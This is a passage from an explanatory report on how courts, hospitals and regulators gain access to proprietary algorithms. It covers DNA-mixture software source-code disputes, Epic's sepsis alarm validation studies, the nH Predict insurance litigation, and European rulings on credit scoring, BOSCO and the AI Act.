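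None of the experts found a critical flaw, and Lemieux admitted the STRmix evidence in March 2025. The defence had argued that the software should meet the engineering standards used for aircraft and nuclear controls, where an error can kill. Lemieux replied that a faulty brake causes harm at once, whereas lawyers can challenge a DNA result before a jury acts on it, which assumes that the lawyers can find the error.

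### TrueAllele and *State v. Pickett*

Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, has fought harder than STRmix's makers to keep its code closed. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. According to The Markup, neither the crime laboratories that use it nor the researchers who published peer-reviewed validation studies of it had seen the code by 2021. Defendants had asked courts for access about 20 times without success.

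*TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' own list of rulings, shows that judges usually sided with the company. A Los Angeles trial court granted access to the code in the *Chubbs* case, but an appeals court reversed the order. Courts in Pennsylvania, Ohio, Maryland, Missouri and Washington State refused access, and a Georgia court did so as recently as February 2026. A Virginia trial court was among the exceptions, ordering production of the code in 2019.

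The most influential exception was a New Jersey case in which prosecutors accused Corey Pickett and another man of firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl. Associated Press (2021) reported that the DNA on two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, but that TrueAllele linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns. The trial judge refused to let Pickett's lawyers see the code before they cross-examined Mark Perlin, the program's inventor.

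In February 2021 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision and ordered access under a protective order. It reasoned that a court could not find that the software correctly carried out the underlying science unless independent experts could examine its instructions. It called the earlier rulings in favour of TrueAllele a "house of cards" because they rested on one another and had not dealt with Pickett's objections.

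Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March, and the state sought permission to appeal three weeks later. The company's list of rulings has no later entries on the case and records no findings from a review. The appeal decision had settled only Pickett's right to examine the software, not whether TrueAllele was reliable.

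The ruling had a clearer effect in federal court, where prosecutors in Pittsburgh were relying on a TrueAllele ratio of 21.4 trillion to connect Lafon Ellis to a handgun. Three weeks after *Pickett*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) ordered disclosure of the code, calling the DNA evidence central to the case and the New Jersey court's analysis persuasive. The original terms let Ellis's experts view the code only on a read-only iPad and take notes by hand. After they objected, they won an electronic copy they could run and test.

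Ellis pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on what his experts had found. One of them testified in a later case, in which police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card. TrueAllele produced a ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson, and he too asked for the source code. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states rejected his request. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) said that the expert had not identified any specific problem from reading the code in *Ellis*, and that Anderson's lawyers had not asked to be released from the earlier protective order to present one.

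This is weak evidence that the review found no serious flaw, because the expert got less access than he wanted and a protective order forbade him to discuss the code freely. If the same experts had published a full report, even one that found no flaws, other defendants and judges could have relied on it.

### Wexler's argument against a special privilege

The law professor Rebecca Wexler gives the fullest argument for opening such software in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She argues that courts should not recognise a privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases. A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence, such as the one that protects conversations between lawyers and clients.

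Trade secret law protects a business from competitors who would take its information and profit from it, and a defendant is not usually a competitor. If the defence might leak the secret, a judge can limit that risk with a protective order. A trade secret privilege goes further than necessary, because it keeps the evidence from the defendant altogether. Wexler also expects that companies would claim the privilege too often, since the defence can hardly dispute the importance of a secret it has not seen. She would still require the defence to show that the code was relevant, as with any other evidence.

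In *Ellis*, the *Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU of Pennsylvania as Amici Curiae* (2020) argued that due process and the defendant's right to confront adverse witnesses both require prosecutors who rely on a program's output to disclose its source code. Wexler's position does not depend on this constitutional argument, because a court can reject the privilege under evidence law.

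FST supports Wexler's case most clearly. For years courts accepted the laboratory's reasons for secrecy, but the first expert to read the code found that the program did not work as the laboratory had described. STRmix's developers have repeatedly let defence experts read its code under protective orders, and it is still the most widely used of the three programs, which counters the fear that disclosure will ruin a developer. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, even the inventor of Cybergenetics' TrueAllele cites the earlier defence review as evidence of the company's transparency.

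### Reading the code or testing the results

Developers reply that testing is a better guide to reliability than reading code. Perlin estimated that a person would need about eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's code at ten lines an hour, though defence lawyers disputed the figure. Even then, the reader may miss an important bug, whereas testing the program on known mixtures measures how often it links the wrong person to a sample, which is what a court wants to know.

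Developers can cite a great deal of testing. Lemieux reports that the FBI's validation study of STRmix found that the program wrongly supported including a non-contributor in 0.1 per cent of comparisons and wrongly excluded a real contributor in 6.1 per cent. Another study found rates of 1.35 and 2.07 per cent for the same two errors. Most wrong inclusions occur because some strangers share many of the alleles in a mixture by chance, not because of software errors. In *Anderson* the government produced 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer reviewed, but the government's expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, had helped to write seven of those.

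Defence experts in the TrueAllele cases had little evidence to counter these figures. Two computer scientists told the court in *Ellis* that software averages about six flaws per thousand lines, which would mean about a thousand in TrueAllele. Bove dismissed the same average in *Anderson* as speculation because nobody had connected it to a particular flaw in the program. That objection had some merit, but a defendant without access to the code has few ways to find such a flaw.

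A program can also pass thousands of tests and still fail on a rare combination of inputs that no test included, just as random applications may not expose a flaw in a lending model. STRmix's makers, for example, had considered the conditions that triggered the Queensland fault unlikely and had not specifically tested for them.

STRmix's own list contradicts Lemieux's claim that testing on known samples had uncovered every coding error in the program to date. An outside laboratory found the first fault by repeating the program's calculations by hand, and the Queensland fault emerged from casework. Lemieux himself mentions a California criminologist who found three errors by hand calculation. That method requires detailed output from the program and a published method to compare it with, but not the source code or a sample whose contributors are known. It would be much harder with a program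 that printed only a final ratio.

Reading the code and testing the results therefore catch different faults. Testing better estimates how often a program is wrong on ordinary samples. Reading the code can expose an undisclosed step, as with FST, or a missing safeguard, like the one Martin noticed in STRmix, and can suggest which unusual samples to test. Neither method can correct the error when an analyst enters the wrong number of contributors. The most useful access for a defendant would include both the code and a working copy of the program, so that the defense expert could change a suspicious step and see how much the likelihood ratio changed.

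### Recent rulings and a stalled bill

American courts increasingly accept that validation is enough to put the software's results before a jury. In *Anderson*, the defence had TrueAllele's algorithm, a log of changes to its code, a computer running the program and about 27,000 other DNA profiles to test it on. Bove held that a method need only be testable, and that the defence could have tested this one without the source code. He added that other rules, not a *Daubert* hearing, govern how the defence obtains evidence from the prosecution. The decision therefore makes TrueAllele results easier to admit, but does not rule out an order like the one in *Ellis*.

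A federal appeals court in the west was more cautious in *United States v. Russell* (2024), holding that the trial judge's admission of STRmix evidence without a *Daubert* hearing was not a harmless error. The court relied heavily on a 2021 draft review in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, found no established criteria for judging complex mixtures with little DNA. NIST dropped that concern from the final review in December 2024, but still found too little public data for an independent assessment of the software. Bove replied that admissibility has never depended on such outside review.

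Representative Mark Takano introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none of the versions became law. The bill would abolish the trade secret privilege in federal criminal cases and give the defence the source code and a working copy of the program. Defendants' access would no longer depend on the kind of discretion under which Ellis got the code and Anderson did not. The bill would also direct NIST to set testing standards for forensic software and bar federal investigators from using software that did not meet them.

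## Two health-care tools: Epic's sepsis alarm and UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A hospital can check a prediction tool against what later happened to its patients, even when the vendor keeps the model secret. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with Epic's sepsis alarm, which hundreds of American hospitals were using, and reported in 2021 that it had missed two cases in three. Patients had no such records to test when UnitedHealth stopped paying for their rehabilitation, so they had to sue the insurer to find out how it used a tool called nH Predict.

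### How the sepsis alarm worked

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality.

Epic Systems sells the electronic record system that many hospitals use for notes, test results and prescriptions. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside the record and gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

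Epic published little about the model, but it said in 2021 that administrators at customer hospitals had access to the full formula and its inputs, and that a website for customers gave accuracy figures. Its position was therefore much like Northpointe's on COMPAS, with the method open only to buyers. But a hospital also has a detailed record of how each case turned out, which a court using COMPAS usually lacks.

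### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores Epic's software had calculated at their own hospital with the patients' records. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7 per cent of the stays involved sepsis.

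The researchers used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well the score separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 in Michigan.

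Counts per 1,000 typical stays show how the alarm performs day to day on a ward more clearly than the AUC does. In Michigan, about 66 of these 1,000 patients developed sepsis. With the threshold at 6, within the range Epic recommended, the alarm went off for 181 patients, of whom only 22 had sepsis. The other 159 alarms were false, and 44 patients developed sepsis without any alarm.

The benefit was smaller than the 22 correct alarms suggest, because doctors had often recognised the illness themselves. Across the 1,000 stays, the alarm picked out only about five patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess 181 people to find those five.

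One of the Michigan researchers told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes for payment. They can show that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but they are a poor guide to when it began, which matters because an alarm is useful only if it comes early.

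The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. If a doctor ordered antibiotics at noon and the score jumped at 12.15, the alarm would be correct but would give the doctor no new information. It would still count as a success when measured against billing codes. A customer could in principle have noticed this problem from the list of inputs, but it took a comparison with patients' records to show how much it mattered.

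### Epic's reply and the second version

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The company argued that the researchers had assumed a hypothetical set-up and ignored the tuning a hospital does before switching the alarm on. It also said their threshold was low, which would suit a team that wants to check many patients, and suggested a higher one for ward doctors and nurses.

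The point about the threshold has limited force. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the tool would also have missed more than 44 of the 66 sepsis cases. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, since it measures performance across every possible cut-off.

Epic had a stronger case if it meant that results differ between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Michigan's result was a good reason for other hospitals to run the same test, but they could not predict their own results from it.

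In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed several of the criticisms. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the ones before it. Epic trained it to predict a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients.

The largest outside test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had first tuned the model to their own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Epic's own figures for three sites, which the researchers got from two Epic employees on a Microsoft Teams call, were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results supported the company's account.

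They also ran the old version silently alongside the new one, and the new version did better at every site and every threshold. But the improvement looks smaller to staff on the ward, as shown in the following table, which is based on the rates in the two studies.

| Per 1,000 hospital visits | Michigan, version 1 | Michigan, version 2 | MetroHealth, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 66 | 41 | 18 |
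| Of these, alarm went off | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Of these, no alarm | 44 | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 159 | 165 | 43 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 12% | 13% | 20% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The later study included emergency visits, defined sepsis differently and set each hospital's threshold so that the alarm would detect 60 per cent of cases. Even so, Michigan's staff would have faced nearly eight alarms for each sepsis patient detected.

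The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some of the sickest arrivals. The new version cannot reliably score a patient in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis by the end of that hour. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the alarm caught to about 42 per cent.

Catching 60 per cent of cases required a threshold score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that the model works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that develop during a long and complicated stay, which are more common at specialist hospitals. They advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

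Many hospitals don't do this with their prediction tools. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, according to Epic, while more than 100 health-care organisations still had the original. The study was not designed to measure whether either version saves lives.

### A label for predictive tools

A hospital without the staff for such a test has to rely on what the vendor discloses. For nearly two years, a federal rule has required vendors to disclose a lot of information.

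The rule, known as HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified products. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with certified software has had to give users 31 facts about it, which the agency calls "source attributes". Others call the list a model card or a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the contents:

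- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what it is for, which patients it is meant for, and its known risks and limits;
- what data the developer trained it on;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

The developer must also manage the tool's risks. It does not have to hand over the code or the weights.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that people who use the software must be able to reach a plain-language description directly on the screen, by clicking through to more detail, or by following a link. The patients whom the tool scores have no equivalent right to see the description.

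A label like this would have helped with the first sepsis model, since a careful reader could have asked why the validation relied on billing codes. It would not have revealed the AUC of 0.63, because the developer reports its own results. Michigan also could not have learned from a label for the second version that it should set its threshold at 14.

The requirement is about to end. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, including the one that contains the model card. The final version, which ONC issued on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports, but it still deletes the model card. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule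 to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) lists the deleted paragraphs, which cover both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The requirement applies until the deletion takes effect on 28 December 2026, a date confirmed in GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026).

ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety came under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal anti-discrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

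A large majority of commenters on the model card wanted to keep it. Some pointed out that its main readers had always been the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys and check them afterwards, not the doctors on duty. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. ONC's observation about clinicians may well be correct, but it doesn't answer this objection, because every patient can benefit if a committee reads the card just once, before the purchase.

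From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Large hospital groups can probably insist on getting them, but a small hospital may have no more success than New York's prison department, whose contract left ownership of its parole tool with the vendor.

### nH Predict and the decision to stop paying

The second tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Many older Americans have a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance scheme. When a patient has had a stroke or broken a hip, the plan may pay for some weeks of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth, which runs such plans, began using nH Predict in July 2019. The tool came from naviHealth, which manages this kind of care and which UnitedHealth later bought.

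The families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They allege that the company let nH Predict override doctors' judgements and refused care that patients were entitled to. UnitedHealth denies this, and a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that nH Predict is not used to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

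A doctor's signature on each refusal could fit either account, so the important question is how far staff could depart from the prediction. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), by the law professor Ignacio Cofone, cites an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which found that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the tool's predictions. If the tool predicted 17 days for someone with a broken hip, 1 per cent would be about four hours. A target that tight would leave a patient's own doctor with little influence, whoever signed the decision.

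A Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report, *Refusal of Recovery*, found that UnitedHealth denied 10.9 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The increase alone does not show what effect the tool had, because UnitedHealth had also given naviHealth a larger role in managing these claims, and a stricter policy applied by people could have produced the same figures.

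The plaintiffs in the lawsuit say that about nine in ten appealed refusals were overturned, but that fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Cofone concludes that the system made errors on a large scale and that almost none were corrected. That may be right, but the patients who appeal are likely to be those with the strongest cases, so the nine-in-ten rate may not apply to the other refusals.

### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce

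In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The documents the plaintiffs could demand depended on which of their claims survived. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether nH Predict is accurate.

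UnitedHealth first tried to limit discovery to the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on what the company had to hand over, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in each of seven categories (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It may withhold |
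|---|---|---|
| Claims policies | Policies and staff training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017; all documents analysing or discussing nH Predict | Policies for two kinds of facility where naviHealth does not use the tool; a broad set of documents on medical standards |
| Development | Documents on how the tool works, its goals, its expected benefits and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions; the developers' names | The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
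| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into its use of nH Predict or other AI for post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
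| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Names and contact details of staff who decided the cases of 300 members; names of those who trained staff on the tool | The same details for every member's case, which would cover thousands of staff |

UnitedHealth kept its source code by arguing that it was irrelevant to the claim that the company broke a promise about who makes decisions, not by claiming a trade secret. Elkins agreed. Under the order, the plaintiffs may learn what the tool's designers intended and whether a coordinator risked a bad evaluation for departing from a prediction, but their experts cannot rerun the tool on a patient's case. In the criminal cases over DNA software, by contrast, the defence wanted the code because the program's reliability was itself in dispute.

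The documents go to the plaintiffs, not to the public or other patients. Cofone describes the order as disclosure "under specific conditions", but the order contains no confidentiality terms, so any limit on what the plaintiffs may pass on would have to come from a separate order or agreement. In February the two sides filed a *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026) to keep documents submitted with UnitedHealth's opposition to disclosure out of public view.

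Elkins gave the company 21 days. It asked for more time because of the volume of records. Hilton reports tens of thousands of documents in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The court granted a further extension in May.

In its latest ruling, the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The plaintiffs want back part of the premiums they paid, and their *Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which bars claims that would second-guess prices filed with a regulator. None of these rulings decides whether nH Predict made the decisions.

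### Why patients could not run the hospitals' test

The Michigan researchers could compare the alarm's scores with patients' outcomes without a court order because their hospital had both. A nursing-facility patient who is refused coverage knows only about their own case, while UnitedHealth has nH Predict's predictions, the coverage decisions and the appeals for everyone else.

Even with all those records, nH Predict would be harder to test than the sepsis alarm. Doctors agree reasonably well on whether a patient developed sepsis, but whether someone needed another ten days of rehabilitation is a matter of judgement. If a patient's care stopped on day 17, no one can observe how they would have fared had it continued to day 27. A researcher could count falls or returns to hospital after coverage ended, but would also need similar patients who stayed longer for comparison.

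Hospitals and insurers also have different incentives. A hospital that buys a poor alarm wastes its nurses' time and may lose patients, so it has some reason to look for faults. An insurer saves money when its tool predicts a short stay. It could test the tool more easily than anyone else, but it would lose money if it found that the predictions were too short.

Discovery can uncover evidence that no performance test would reveal, such as a manager's instructions or a projected saving. But it is slow. More than two years passed between the complaint and the March order, and the patients in such cases are old and ill. Discovery is also limited to material relevant to the surviving claims, and a settlement could mean that only the lawyers see the findings.

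Cofone argues that insurers should have to disclose much simpler information long before anyone sues, starting with how often they refuse claims and how often appeals succeed. Neither figure would reveal anything about the model's design. The Senate's numbers support this view, since if the insurer had been publishing its refusal rate, the steep rise would have prompted questions by 2021.

Records from a separate Medicare programme show how informative such figures can be. WISeR, a pilot in six states, uses AI vendors to review treatment requests in advance and pays them partly from the savings on refusals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained its records through a public-records lawsuit and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62 of every 100 requests and clinicians then approved 22 of the remaining 38, raising the approval rate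 to 84 per cent. The records also show that in the first three months the government, without telling the public, sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals.

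## European law: when trade secrets give way

Dutch families accused of cheating on their childcare benefits fared no better than UnitedHealth's patients when they tried to find out how software had affected their cases. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. European courts and legislators have since made automated systems somewhat easier to inspect, but access depends on whether the outsider is the person affected, a member of the public or a regulator.

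### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes how the model disproportionately flagged people with a migration background.

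Staff who checked an application saw that its score was high, but not why. Officials told parents who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs, and some reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

The Dutch tax authority often demanded that families repay all the money they had received, sometimes over a small mistake in the paperwork. According to Busuioc and colleagues, the consequences included bankruptcies, lasting damage to mental health and thousands of children being taken into foster care. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. That December, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for its discriminatory use of nationality.

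The model influenced whom officials checked, but officials chose to demand full repayment for minor errors, and the courts let them do so for years. Access to the model could have exposed the use of nationality much sooner, but would not have changed the repayment rule.

### What a refused customer may learn

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk.

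CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but this did not explain her score.

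CK won but still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done its duty, although it had told her nothing more. CK sued again, and the second court noticed that the information she had received suggested her credit was very good, while the refusal was based on the opposite assessment.

That court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the personal data the company had used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the accuracy of this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether European law required these disclosures.

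The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The hypothetical bank in the opening example could give such an explanation by saying that the applicant would have got the loan with €2,000 less debt. The applicant can understand and act on that. But it may also be true that the applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode, and the bank may prefer not to disclose it. Busuioc and colleagues object to explanations because an organisation that explains its own system chooses what outsiders learn, and often nobody checks its account against the system.

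The judgment partly answers the objection. If the two assessments of CK did differ, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, so they could compare an explanation with the model. But someone first has to suspect that the explanation is wrong, and most people will not have two contradictory results to compare.

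### How a court weighs a claimed secret

If a company objects that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court assesses proportionality by weighing the harm that disclosure would do to the company against what the customer needs to understand and contest the decision made about them. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

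Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because European law requires the competing interests to be balanced in each case, and a national legislature cannot decide the result in advance.

This goes further than *Rayner*, the New York parole case, where the request failed once the disputed pages qualified as trade secrets. A European judge would still have to consider what the affected person needed. The comparison isn't exact, since the request in *Rayner* did not come from a prisoner the tool had scored.

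The right covers only decisions that software makes alone, which leaves a large gap. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court narrowed the gap by holding that a score itself counts as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company could still argue, as UnitedHealth does about nH Predict, that its staff make the real decision.

Enforcement is also slow. By the 2025 judgment, more than five years had passed since CK first won, and her case still had to go back to a court in Vienna. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the Court interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. But the Court's interpretation binds other national courts that face the same question, so the next customer's case should be shorter.

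### BOSCO: source code for a watchdog

An explanation may satisfy one customer, but it is less useful for finding errors that affect thousands. In *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, gave the non-profit Civio the right to the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill.

The discount is 35 per cent for households that the law classes as vulnerable and 50 per cent for the severely vulnerable. An electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them against government databases. It then reports that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or cannot be assessed automatically. It gives no reasons when it rejects an applicant, and the supplier has to follow the result.

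Unlike COMPAS and nH Predict, BOSCO belongs to the state and was not trained on data. Programmers translated the legal conditions for the discount into instructions, so anyone who can read the code can compare it with the law line by line, which would be impossible with a neural network.

In September 2018 Civio asked for BOSCO's code, technical specification and test results. The government did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property. Civio received a description of how the program worked and a set of test cases. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that in 2019 the organization reported errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from getting help. Civio argued in court that the program was refusing widows and asking large families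 for consent that the law did not require.

Two lower courts sided with the government. The first court thought the documents already showed how the system worked and dismissed the allegations of errors as unfounded.

**Intellectual property.** Civio argued that BOSCO was in effect a regulation, and that copyright does not cover official texts. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed and treated BOSCO as an ordinary computer program protected by copyright, but found that copyright alone could not justify secrecy. Spanish transparency law lets an agency withhold information only after weighing the harm of disclosure against the public interest in it. Copyright mainly exists so that creators can recover their costs and earn a return, and this reason is weak for a program that a government wrote to carry out a public duty and not to compete in a market. The court added that the government could limit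 any harm by forbidding Civio to distribute or reuse the code, or by requiring confidentiality.

The government's more serious objection was security. A ministry official warned that attackers could study the code for flaws unknown to its makers, then use them to reach databases that record people's incomes, disabilities or status as victims of domestic violence. Such an attack might be hard to detect. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre also reported that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

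The judges could not reopen the lower courts' finding that the risk existed, but they could decide how much weight to give it. They reasoned that if a risk common to all software were enough to justify withholding code, no one would have a right to source code. They also thought disclosure could improve security, since programmers take more care when outsiders will read their work, and independent readers may find flaws early. The government had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contained no personal data, and the government had not described the particular risks of releasing it in enough detail.

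This reasoning is more convincing as a general warning than as an assessment of BOSCO's own weaknesses. A program connected to sensitive records may contain a flaw that an attacker would find first, but the judges had no independent security review of the code. A review before the handover would deal with much of this risk.

The Tribunal Supremo also rejected the first court's view that a description was enough, because only the code would show exactly whether the instructions followed the law, and an automated error repeats in every similar case. This need not conflict with the Court of Justice's view that a formula would be a poor explanation. CK wanted to understand one result, while Civio wanted to find mistakes that the government's own description might omit, like the hidden step in New York's DNA program.

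A private vendor could resist a similar request more easily. The judges relied heavily on the fact that the state had made BOSCO itself, and they found that it lacked the commercial interest a company has in software it sells. But they also rejected the idea that intellectual property automatically justifies a refusal, so a Spanish agency that buys a vendor's program would still have to weigh the competing interests.

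Civio had not received the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after asking for it. Its plans for 2026 included enforcing the ruling.

### What regulators may demand under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets regulators look inside two groups of AI systems without waiting for a customer to sue or a watchdog to file a request. Busuioc and colleagues criticised an early draft as "mainly about secrecy not about visibility", and the final law still withholds from the public most of what regulators collect.

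The Act classes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and allocating public benefits as high-risk. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, oversee them. Under Article 74, an authority proceeds in steps:

1. It asks the provider for the system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. The provider must give full access to whatever the authority needs for its task, remotely where appropriate.
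2. It uses this material to test or audit the system.
3. It may then demand the source code, but only with a reasoned request and on two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and its tests and audits must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Examining the data before the source code makes sense for a learned model, whose code may reveal little. It would work less well for a program like New York's DNA tool, because good test results could leave an authority without grounds to demand the code. BOSCO would probably fall outside the Act, because the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

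Article 74 does not mention a model's weights. However, outside bodies certify some high-risk systems before sale, and the Act lets these bodies examine the trained model and its parameters, again as a last resort.

Under Article 78, regulators may request only data that are strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. An authority can therefore act on evidence that a company's customers may never see.

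The European Commission has two powers of its own over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The first, in Article 91, lets it demand the documents that developers must keep about their models and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request. Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, where the developer can answer questions informally.

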